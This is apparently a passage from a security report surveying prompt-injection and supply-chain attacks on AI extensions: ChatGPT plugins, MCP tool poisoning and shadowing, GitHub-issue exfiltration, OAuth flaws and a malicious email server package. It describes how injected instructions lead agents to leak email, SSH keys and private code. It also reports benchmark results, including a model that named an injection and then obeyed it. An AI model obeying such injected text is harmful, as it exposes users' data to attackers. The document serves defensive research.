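| Training on millions of answers collected through false accounts | Attack | Attack |
| Using a false account to have a model write its software | Unclear | Probably not an attack |
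| Training on conversations that strangers posted online | Probably not an attack | Not an attack |

The narrower definition does not cover a company that openly buys millions of answers, even though this could hurt the provider as much as buying them under false names. However, the provider knows who that customer is and can close its account or sue for breach of contract. If the customer returns under a false name, the narrower definition applies.

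H.R. 8283 covers extraction to "develop" another model, which might include asking Claude to fix a bug in the training software. The ambiguity matters because MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code to write some of its software. A clearer law would apply only when the original model's answers are used as training data or to grade the student model's outputs.

The law would also need a standard of proof. H.R. 8283 lets officials infer a user's purpose from signs such as the volume and timing of queries, but innocent customers' queries can show the same signs. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list, since much of that evidence would come from the accused company's competitors.

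She also asks for explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. H.R. 8283 as introduced has no research exemption, so a foreign university that repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment on GPT-5.4 mini in breach of OpenAI's terms could be put on the list.

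## ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024

Copying a model through its API harms the company that owns it, whereas an unsafe extension mostly harms the user, whose mailbox, files and accounts it can reach. The first large test of this risk to users was the plugin store that OpenAI opened for ChatGPT in March 2023 and closed about a year later. In its launch announcement, OpenAI named twelve outside partners, including Expedia, Slack and the automation service Zapier. It also acknowledged that its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send spam and misuse the information they received.

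### What a plugin consisted of

A plugin developer wrote two text files and ran a server. The first file, the manifest, gave the plugin's name, its login method and two descriptions, one for people browsing the store and one for the model. The second, the API specification, listed the requests the server accepted and the information each one needed. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces simplified versions of both files for the travel site Kayak. Kayak's flight search has an origin field, with a note in plain English that the server will approximate the origin if the user doesn't give one.

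Once a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT put the description for the model and the list of requests into the context, and the model used them to decide when to call Kayak's server.

Some plugins needed access to the user's account with an outside service. They used OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account on another site without learning the password. ChatGPT sent the user to the plugin's website to log in and approve the connection. After receiving a code issued by the site, ChatGPT installed the plugin and could use it on the user's behalf.

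OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them and said it would remove any that changed. But each plugin's code ran on its developer's server, where OpenAI couldn't inspect it.

### A web page that could read mail

The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that text returned by one plugin could make ChatGPT use another. His first example, in *ChatGPT Plugins*, was a web page that made ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin. This did little harm, but Willison reports in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* that Rehberger showed a more harmful version on 19 May 2023.

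The victim had enabled WebPilot, which fetched web pages, and Zapier's plugin, which could read the victim's Gmail. Rehberger explains in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace the Red, that the victim only had to ask ChatGPT to visit a page containing Rehberger's instructions. ChatGPT then fetched the latest email through Zapier, summarised it, added the summary to the end of a web address and had WebPilot open that address, which sent the summary to the attacker's server. The attacker didn't need to own the page, because the instructions could be in a comment on someone else's site.

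Rehberger called this cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an old browser attack. In that attack, a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in, and the site accepts it because the browser attaches the visitor's login. Browsers normally keep the malicious page from seeing the reply, so the main danger is a request that changes something, such as a router's settings. ChatGPT had no such barrier, and Zapier's reply entered the same context as the attacker's instructions, so a request that only read data was dangerous too.

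This also shows the limits of a precaution in OpenAI's own browsing plugin, which could fetch pages but not submit forms. OpenAI said this restriction reduced some risks without eliminating them. A web address can contain data, so fetching a page is enough to send a stolen email.

An attacker did not even need the second request. ChatGPT automatically loaded images from any address in its answer, and injected instructions could make it put part of the conversation into that address. Rehberger reported this on 9 April 2023. OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change.

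Zapier quickly began requiring users to confirm actions through an authenticated step. An ordinary confirmation link in the chat wouldn't have been safe, because the attacker's text could have made ChatGPT open it. OpenAI then published a rule rejecting plugins that took actions without the user's confirmation.

Rehberger doubted that OpenAI enforced the rule. In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth. He tested a few of these and found more that were vulnerable to the same attack, but he doesn't say how many he tested. One was Chat with Code, which managed projects on GitHub. His test page made it switch a user's private projects to public.

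OpenAI removed Chat with Code only after a Reddit user complained that ChatGPT had posted to GitHub by itself, apparently by accident. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* says the removal came a few hours after the story reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such flaws at least four times, with little response. He wanted OpenAI to build protection into ChatGPT so that users didn't depend on each developer to add it.

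### A survey of 268 plugins

To find the whole range of possible attacks, Iqbal and colleagues listed what users, plugins and OpenAI's platform could each do, then worked out how each could use those abilities against the others. They downloaded the manifests and API specifications of the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023 and read them by hand. When a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried the relevant function. They revised their list whenever a test revealed a new attack or ruled one out.

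The table gives the number of plugins they found with the capability for some of these attacks.

| Who might attack whom | Aim | Plugins | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin against user | Take over the user's machine | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked for server passwords or private keys |
| Plugin against user | Take over the user's account with another service | 27 | The store had two Upskillr plugins with the same code but different hosts |
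| Plugin against user | Collect personal data | 35 | PDF Exporter received the text of conversations |
| Plugin against platform | Control the model's session | 6 | AMZPRO made ChatGPT answer only in English |
| Plugin against plugin | Take another plugin's requests | 12 | Jio received requests meant for the shop Tira |
| Plugin against plugin | Take all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia claimed every travel question |

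These numbers measure opportunities for abuse rather than actual abuse. The researchers didn't attack anyone or claim that the developers meant harm. PDF Exporter, for example, has to receive a conversation to turn it into a PDF. The second Upskillr looked suspicious, but its server didn't respond, so the researchers couldn't tell what the plugin was for.

Several of these risks also exist in other software. Fraudsters have long registered lookalike web addresses and published imitation phone apps, and giving a stranger a server password is dangerous with or without an LLM. The new problem was that a plugin's description not only persuaded people to install it, as an app store description does, but also affected what ChatGPT did.

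AMZPRO, which helped people write Amazon product listings, included an instruction to always reply in English. In the exchange shown in the paper, a user asks in Urdu for a shoe listing and gets an answer in English. ChatGPT never called the plugin, so enabling it was enough for the instruction to take effect. This instruction was harmless, but a malicious developer could have put a harmful one in the same place.

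Expedia wrote in its plugin description that ChatGPT should "ALWAYS" use the plugin for any travel-related query. When the researchers enabled it together with plugins from two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which one they preferred. A single session is little evidence of how often this would happen, but the example shows a well-known company competing for customers by instructing the model.

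Mistakes could have similar effects. Tira told people that it sold beauty products but left this out of its description for the model, so ChatGPT sent it questions about groceries. The developer of another plugin, Magic, had told ChatGPT that it didn't need to ask for names or email addresses, but ChatGPT still included them in its request if the user had mentioned them earlier in the conversation.

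OpenAI thanked the researchers but said the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues endangered users and plugins as well as the platform. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as the platform's security, since a user whose email reaches an attacker is harmed even if OpenAI's servers worked as designed.

### Login flaws at three points

Salt Labs, the research arm of the API security company Salt Security, found flaws in how ChatGPT and some plugins used OAuth. Exploiting the three main flaws did not require prompt injection.

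The first vulnerability was in ChatGPT itself. An attacker could create a plugin, obtain an approval code for it and send the victim a link containing the code. If the victim was logged in and clicked the link, ChatGPT installed the attacker's plugin without asking for confirmation. ChatGPT should have checked that the person delivering the code was the one who had started the installation. OAuth's standard way to do this is a random value that ties the code to the session in which the login began.

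The second flaw was in PluginLab, a toolkit that many developers used to build plugins. Its server issued a login code for the member number in a request without checking that the request came from that member. SC Media reports that the number was a hash of the member's email address, which anyone who knew the address could calculate. One affected plugin, AskTheCode, let people ask questions about their GitHub projects. An attacker could use it to read a victim's private code without the victim clicking anything.

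The third flaw affected several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI. These plugins didn't check where the login process sent its code, so an attacker could put their own address in the login link. A victim who clicked the link would send the attacker a code for the victim's account.

Web developers knew about all three mistakes well before LLMs, but plugins made them more serious by connecting ChatGPT to users' private accounts. Salt Security (2024) says that once an attacker had used the first flaw to install a plugin on a victim's account, ChatGPT might forward any of the victim's messages to it. That may overstate the danger, because users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation. If the victim did enable the attacker's plugin, however, it could also have used its description to influence the model, as AMZPRO did.

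TechTarget dates the discovery of the first flaw to June 2023. Salt Labs reported it to OpenAI in July and reported the flaws in the plugins to their developers in September. It published its findings on 13 March 2024, after OpenAI and the developers had fixed the flaws, and said it had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

### Why OpenAI closed the store

Six days later, on 19 March, OpenAI stopped users from starting new conversations with plugins, and on 9 April it ended the existing ones. In a notice quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI gave the popularity of custom GPTs as the reason. These versions of ChatGPT, introduced in November 2023, have their own instructions and files. OpenAI didn't cite security as a reason. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that plugins lacked "product market fit", according to Gizmodo.

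GPTs, which replaced plugins, kept much of their design. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins. A GPT could contact outside services through "actions", which Iqbal and colleagues describe as similar in structure to plugins, and Salt Security warned that GPTs posed similar risks. Users had been able to combine plugins from unrelated developers in one conversation, whereas each GPT came with the actions its builder had chosen. This probably helped by leaving fewer chances for text from one outside source to trigger an unrelated developer's tool, although a GPT that could both browse the web and read mail would still have been exposed.

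### What the successors inherited

OpenAI introduced MCP-based apps in ChatGPT in 2025 and opened a review process for them that December (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). According to Timms's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins* (2026), OpenAI replaced its app directory with a "Plugin Directory" on 9 July 2026. These new plugins are packages that can contain skills, connected apps or both. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs in favour of plugins. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected business customers.

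Timms, whose company sells one of these integrations, notes that people can again use several connectors in one conversation. This brings back the conditions for cross-plugin request forgery, but users now have controls that the 2023 store lacked. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four possible settings:

- ask before reading or changing anything
- read freely but ask before making changes
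- approve low-risk actions automatically
- approve everything

With these settings, ChatGPT now handles confirmation itself, as Rehberger asked in 2023. The Chat with Code attack would trigger a request for approval under either of the first two settings. The Zapier attack is harder to stop this way because it began by reading an email, which the second setting allows without approval. Preventing the theft would then depend on the model not following the injected instructions, or on ChatGPT blocking the transfer of the summary to an unknown address.

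The model still decides which extension to use. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant, so developers still have a reason to exaggerate in their plugin descriptions. Some plugins now have an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which OpenAI grants after checking their quality, reliability and usefulness, but the same page warns companies that the badge doesn't replace their own security review. Because developers can still connect an app to their own servers, an app may behave differently after a reviewer has approved it.

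OpenAI is still tightening the login step. Its *Plugin UI changelog* for August 2026 lists support for a standard that has a login server identify itself when it returns a code, so ChatGPT can tell which service the code came from. Nothing changes for servers that don't support the standard.

Extensions can now reach much more than they could in 2023. Zapier, for example, moved from a ChatGPT plugin that year to actions inside GPTs and then to an MCP server, which it says can connect a model to more than 9,000 apps and carry out 40,000 kinds of action.

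## Attacks through MCP servers

Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024. Unlike a ChatGPT plugin, which worked only inside ChatGPT, an MCP server works with any application that supports the protocol, so a developer writes the connection to a mail service or a database only once. The same attack can also work against many of these applications, because they all pass a server's text to a model in much the same way.

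### Host, client and server

The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the programming editor Cursor. A server is a program that offers tools. For each server the user adds, the host creates a client, which handles the connection to that server. The server can run on the user's computer and exchange messages with the client through the operating system's standard input and output (stdio), or run elsewhere and communicate over the web.

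The client requests a list of tools from each server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description, and a schema that lists and describes the tool's inputs. The host adds all of this to the model's context, and later adds the result of every call. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that the protocol doesn't limit the length or content of a tool's description. Someone who controls a server can therefore insert text into the model's context through the tool descriptions, the input descriptions and the results.

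Each client talks to only one server, which keeps the servers' messages apart. The host then combines these messages into one context. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification makes the host responsible for this step, as well as for security policy and the user's consent.

Remote and local MCP servers handle credentials differently. For a remote server, the user logs in through OAuth and the client receives an access token, which it sends with its requests. A local server reads its credentials from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts, which often come from a configuration file on the user's disk. The security company Trail of Bits found that many MCP programs store long-term API keys unencrypted, often in files that every account on the computer can read. The model doesn't need to see these keys, but it can read them if the user has also connected a tool that opens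 files.

### Instructions in a tool description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) described an attack it called tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides a prompt injection in a tool description. The company, which develops security software for agents, built a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description also instructed the model to read Cursor's configuration file and the user's private SSH key, which is used to log in to other computers, and to pass both to the tool in an extra field. Cursor's agent did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog hid the part of the input that contained the key.

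In that experiment, the model had to call the adding tool because the call carried the stolen data. Invariant Labs ran a second experiment in which the attack worked without a call to the malicious tool. They connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious server with another adding tool, whose description claimed that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, Cursor used only the trusted tool, but it sent the message to the attacker's address.

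This variant is called shadowing. It works because the model reads every tool description before it chooses a tool, and nothing in the context limits a description's influence to its own tool. Expedia's plugin description influenced ChatGPT in the same way by claiming all travel questions, but Expedia only wanted the model to pick its plugin, whereas a shadowing attacker changes how the model uses someone else's tool. A reviewer who inspected the email tool would find nothing wrong with it, as *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out. Running the malicious server in a sandbox wouldn't help either, since the attack only needs the model to read the server's tool description.

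A user who reads every tool description at installation can still be attacked, because a server can change its descriptions later. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the malicious server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. The second time the server started, it sent a new description that interfered with a trusted WhatsApp server. Some hosts showed users the original description but didn't report changes to it. When the user next sent a WhatsApp message, the agent replaced the recipient's number and added the user's chat history to the text.

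The host asked for confirmation before sending the message. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like the message "Hi", because the user would have had to scroll far to the right to see the chat history.

An attacker can also use a tool description that never changes but contains conditional instructions. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a description with instructions for the model to forward the whole conversation, but only when the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". Trying out a new server for an afternoon might not reveal the attack.

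*MCPThreatHive* (2026) traces the problem of changed descriptions to the protocol, which has no way to pin a description to a version, so an audit covers only what the server sent that day. Invariant Labs recommends that the host store a hash of each approved description and check later versions against it. This would have caught the WhatsApp attack but not the email attack, whose description was malicious from the start.

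### How often poisoned descriptions work

Invariant Labs sells protection against these attacks, and its demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but don't measure how often they succeed. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of the success rate. They took 45 real MCP servers with a total of 353 tools, added one poisoned tool at a time, and gave the model a harmless request. An attack counted as successful if the model then wrote a call to one of the server's legitimate tools for the attacker's purpose. Calling the poisoned tool itself counted as a failed attack.

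Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Attacks that altered a value in a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, worked in 46.7% of cases. Attacks that triggered a different action from the one requested worked less often, at 36.7% when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. The difference makes sense because changing one value leaves the model doing roughly what the user asked. Models almost never recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, refused in under 3% of cases.

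Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models only partly support this. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four models, from 14.0% to 41.8% for the smallest. With reasoning off, the rate showed no clear trend with size. It was 14.0% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 5.1% for 14 billion, 23.7% for 32 billion and 17.2% for 235 billion.

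The benchmark is also hard to reuse. The paper reports 1,348 cases, but its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497, the number that *MCP-ITP* (2026) uses. The benchmark includes labels for the original results but no program for scoring new ones. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) uses its own scoring program, but only 203 cases contained the information that program needed.

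Shaikh and Montaruli tested 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 set-ups on 22–24 July 2026. Eleven set-ups used frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and one called a model's API directly. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they executed the tool calls. They planted a secret in a folder and ran a server that recorded anything sent to the attacker's address. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid tests, but the rate varied widely between models.

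| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 faced the same attacks, so the fall in the attacks' success rate between them is good evidence that a developer can greatly reduce the problem. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 tests and cited the poisoned description, something models hardly ever did in MCPTox. However, in four of the ten tests Sonnet 5 failed, it called the text a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

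Some of the low rates are less reassuring. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% here, and a model released in January 2025 is unlikely to have become so much safer. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure whether each model could complete the tasks without an attack. If R1 made few tool calls overall, that would have counted as resistance. Fable 5's figure excludes tests in which the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model answered. Counting all of these as successful attacks would raise it to 13.5%, but that is an extreme assumption because a blocked request does no harm.

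The attacks counted as successful in this test also did different amounts of harm. Of the 2,113 successful attacks, 255 delivered the secret to the attacker's address and another 487 reached that address without the secret. In most of the rest, the model made the harmful call, but the test had no working connection behind it. Usually the call went to one of the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded it. A real attacker's tool would have kept the call's contents, so 255 probably understates how many thefts would have occurred in real attacks.

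The attacks were the same for every model and came from published techniques, which developers may have used in training. A real attacker could adjust the description until it worked. *MCP-ITP* automates that adjustment, and Shaikh and Montaruli report that it reached a success rate of 84.2% while evading detection. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested a version of MCP for web pages, found only a partial improvement between model generations. For each of the five attacks that relied on misleading descriptions, the average success rate fell by at most 18 percentage points from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It didn't change for two of them, one of which never worked on any model.

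### An honest server with a hostile issue

The second kind of attack needs no malicious server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack through the official server for GitHub, which hosts public and private code repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

The company set up a test account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. It then filed an issue on the game asking for more information about the game's author. The account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the game's open issues. Claude read the planted issue, went through the private repositories, and wrote what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read because the repository was public. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the owner's salary and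 plan to move to South America.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. This is understandable because an agent working through a list of issues may make dozens of harmless calls before a harmful one.

GitHub couldn't fix this by correcting its server, because the server worked as intended. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private repositories because it was working through the user's account. To GitHub, the attack looked like an authorised user reading private files and opening a pull request.

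*GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison's post on the case, identifies three conditions that together make such a theft possible, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". The agent has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. Here, the token for the user's account gave Claude access to private data, the attacker's text came from a public issue, and the data went out in a pull request. Rehberger's theft of email through ChatGPT had needed Zapier for access to private data and WebPilot to read the attacker's text and send the data out. The GitHub server met all three conditions by itself, so a rule against combining risky extensions wouldn't have prevented the theft.

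Removing any one condition would have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs suggests allowing an agent to use only one repository per session, which would have kept Claude in the Pac-Man repository with nothing private to disclose. However, this also prevents legitimate work across several repositories, such as updating a shared library and the programs that use it. Read-only access would have blocked the pull request, but the agent would also have been unable to fix the bugs it read about.

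It can be hard to tell whether an agent has a way to send data out. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* concerns a server that Anthropic wrote for the workplace chat service Slack and no longer maintains. Even an agent allowed to post only in one private channel can leak data to outsiders, because Slack automatically fetches linked pages to show a preview. An injected instruction can make the agent post a link with stolen data in its address, and fetching the preview then leaks the data. ChatGPT's automatic loading of images leaked data in the same way in 2023.

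In the WhatsApp study, Invariant Labs also tried an attack that required no malicious server, only a message sent to the user. The agent read the message while listing recent chats and disclosed the user's contacts. The researchers found this harder than poisoning a tool description. They suggest this is because models give tool results less authority than descriptions, and because results are less prominent in the context.

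Wang and colleagues suppose instead that tool results are more prominent to the model than tool descriptions. When they moved injections written for tool results into descriptions, the success rate fell to almost zero, which they attribute to a result being the most recent text the model has read. Both teams may have found only that an injection written for one place works badly in another. Neither compared attacks that were equally well adapted to their position, so the evidence doesn't show which place is more dangerous.

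### Ordinary flaws in the connecting code

An MCP server can also have ordinary software flaws that an attacker can exploit without deceiving a model. *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes such a flaw in a WhatsApp server, probably the same program that Invariant Labs had used as its trusted server.

This server has a second component, the bridge, which connects to the user's WhatsApp account and accepts commands on a local network port. Before version 0.2.1, the bridge didn't check who was sending the commands, and it let the sender attach any file by giving its location on the disk. According to OSV, any program running under the same user's account could therefore send WhatsApp messages in the user's name and read files such as SSH keys. Such a program can often read those files anyway, but the flaw gave it access to the user's WhatsApp account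 and an inconspicuous way to send the files to someone.

The database rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. The developers could fix it as they would in any other program, by requiring a password or token for the port and restricting attachments to one folder, but tool poisoning has no comparable fix.

Shaikh and Montaruli cite a report by the company OX Security that lists 14 numbered vulnerabilities in MCP software. Some of them let an attacker run commands on the user's computer through the stdio connection. The permissions of the user's account are usually the only limit on a local server, so such a flaw can expose everything the user can open.

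Some attacks require both the model and a software flaw. Suppose a tool inserts a file name, unchecked, into an operating system command. If the file name contains a second command, the server runs that too. Programmers call this a taint-style vulnerability, because untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation without a check. The attacker may have no direct access to the server, but the model does, and it may pass the dangerous text along. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that agents passed such text along in 56.6% of trials.

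The researchers reduced the rate to 0.04% by adding a warning about the specific flaw to the tool's description and having the agent reconsider each call before making it. Most of the improvement came from having the agent reconsider, which cut the rate to 2.2% without a warning. Their approach is useful for servers that nobody maintains any more. Otherwise it is better to fix the code, because the result then doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

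### What the authorisation rules prevent

MCP's rules for logging in to remote servers have changed several times. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of March 2025 used OAuth 2.1, an updated version of the standard ChatGPT plugins had used. Its worked example assumed that the MCP server also handled the login. Under the current rules, an authorisation server issues tokens and the MCP server accepts them. The same organisation can still run both, but a company can also use its existing login system for all its MCP servers.

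When several MCP servers share a login system, a server that accepts any token from that system creates a risk. Suppose an employee connects a calendar server and a room-booking server, and an attacker controls the second. The attacker could take the employee's token for the room-booking server and use it on the calendar server. Rules that Descope, which sells login software, dates to June 2025 require each token to name the server it is for and each server to reject tokens meant for another. A calendar server that follows these rules would reject the attacker's token.

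The revision of 28 July 2026 mainly protects the client from confusing one login system with another. A host may connect to dozens of servers that use different login systems, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tricks the client into sending the attacker a login code from a legitimate system. The client must now check the identifier that the login system includes in its response. OpenAI added this check to ChatGPT's plugins in August. Clients must also store credentials separately for each login system and never use them with a different one, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes.

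The Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes guidance on MCP, describes six such refinements in the July revision and says none is fundamentally new. Dissanayaka (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, a post on the foundation's site, that they codify lessons from earlier failures, including confused deputies. The confused deputy in these cases is a server or client that misuses a token, so the token rules don't prevent a model from misreading an email.

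MCP's security rules help only if developers apply them. In the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), authorisation was optional, and local servers weren't supposed to use the protocol's authorisation process. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which 40.55% had no authentication. The figure doesn't separate servers that reach private data from those where a lack of authentication may be harmless, such as servers that return weather forecasts.

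Even perfect authentication wouldn't have stopped the email and GitHub attacks. In the email attack, the malicious server could have authenticated correctly because it never impersonated another server, and the trusted server received a valid request from the right client on behalf of the right user. The GitHub attack involved only one server, which was genuine. Like the mail service in the earlier mailbox example, the trusted email server and GitHub's server had no way to check whether the user wanted the request.

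Authorisation can still limit the damage, because it also determines what a token allows. The Model Context Protocol rules advise clients to request only the permissions they need and ask for more later. A token restricted to the Pac-Man repository would have prevented the theft. But if a server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, the client asks for everything on the server's list of supported permissions. That list is meant to be minimal, so the protection depends on how carefully the server's developer wrote it.

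Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* makes a similar point about the July changes. The changes strengthen how a client proves its identity to a server, but the specification leaves others to decide whether each request is allowed and to record who asked for what. Tigera sells security software, but its description of the gap matches the cases.

### Who has to check the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli sent four organisations five reports of tool poisoning and related problems, and the organisations rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that the protection against changed descriptions is "host-side review of tool calls", not a notification that the attacker controls. LangChain, the most widely downloaded framework in the study, said its library should pass on a server's information unchanged and was the wrong place to validate it. Microsoft said an attacker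 would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.

The maintainers' answer is consistent with the specification, which makes the host responsible for consent and security policy. It is also a reasonable design, because a malicious server won't announce that it has changed a description, and only the host has the user's request, every server's text and the proposed call together.

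But reviewing calls works only if the user can see them in full. Cursor's dialog hid the stolen key in one experiment and the chat history in another, and a user who has chosen "Always Allow" sees no dialog at all. The host could compare descriptions itself instead of relying on the user to notice a strange call. The July 2026 revision lets clients keep a copy of a server's tool list for a period that the server chooses, according to the maintainers' post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This saves traffic but doesn't protect against a changed description, because the client accepts whatever list the server sends when the period ends.

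None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined checks the content of descriptions. Nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, so the choice among these nine made little difference overall. The researchers also built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they legitimately referred to another tool.

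One framework, Pydantic AI, did better because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, though its developers hadn't written this rule to stop tool poisoning. Fourteen of the 45 attacks gave the malicious tool the name of a legitimate one, so they failed before the model read anything, and the attack success rate against Pydantic AI was 16.6%. An attacker could get past the rule by choosing another name, as most of the other 31 attacks did.

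## Malicious packages and skills in public registries

Users usually get MCP servers and skills from a registry, a public catalogue that almost anyone can upload to. The frameworks that load these extensions mostly don't check them, so users depend on the registry's operators, or on someone else who monitors it, to notice malicious ones.

### An email server that turned malicious after two days

On 15 September 2025, a developer with 31 other packages uploaded postmark-mcp to npm, a registry for JavaScript code. The package was an MCP server that let an AI assistant send email through the Postmark service. On 17 September he released version 1.0.16, according to The Hacker News (2025). From that version on, the server sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

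Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. The developer had copied the official code from GitHub and added one line, according to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft. Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour. The developer didn't reply when Koi asked about it, but he deleted the package. It was gone from npm by 25 September, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), and a public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared the next day. Copies already installed kept forwarding mail.

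The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total. Koi put the number at 1,500 a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi counted each active download as a separate organisation. Download counts also include repeat installations and automated copying, so there may have been far fewer victims.

Koi says the tool worked flawlessly for 15 versions and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. The developer released all those versions between 15 and 17 September, so this tool was legitimate for about two days. A high version number is therefore poor evidence of a long record.

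Someone who read every line of version 1.0.15 before installing it would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious code was added later. If their software updated automatically, it would then have replaced the copy they had inspected. Comparing tool descriptions, as Invariant Labs recommends, wouldn't have helped either, because the description didn't change. A confirmation dialog would have shown an ordinary email, because the model filled in the recipient, subject and text as before and the server's code added the hidden recipient afterwards.

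Version pinning, which means accepting only one exact version of a package, would have protected anyone who had pinned 1.0.15 but kept the malicious version in place for anyone who had pinned 1.0.16. A company could instead refuse any version less than two weeks old. That would have been enough here, since the package disappeared within eight days of the change, but the rule delays security fixes and only works if somebody else examines new versions in the meantime.

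### How a skill differs from a code package

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and instructions in plain language. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent loads a skill in stages. It first reads the name and description, then loads the full instructions if the skill seems relevant to the task, and runs any bundled scripts only when it needs them. Of the 31,132 skills analysed in the paper, 88.5% had no scripts.

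Unlike an ordinary package, a skill can carry an attack written in English, because an agent acts on the skill's documentation. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that told the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking or telling the user. The postmark-mcp package stole email the same way, using an added line of code. A code scanner might have found that line, but the email skill's instruction was plain text.

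Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko showed in 2025 that prompt injections work in skill files. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that the three got past Claude Code's guardrails using only instruction files. Separating instructions from data, as *ASIDE* tries to do, wouldn't solve this, because the agent is supposed to treat a skill as instructions. It has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's purpose, which is much harder than recognising that an instruction doesn't belong in an email.

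A skill also usually inherits the agent's access. For OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, Snyk (2026) says this includes the command line, the user's files, stored credentials, email and chat accounts, and a memory that lasts between sessions. A malicious skill can write to that memory, so deleting the skill may not undo its effects.

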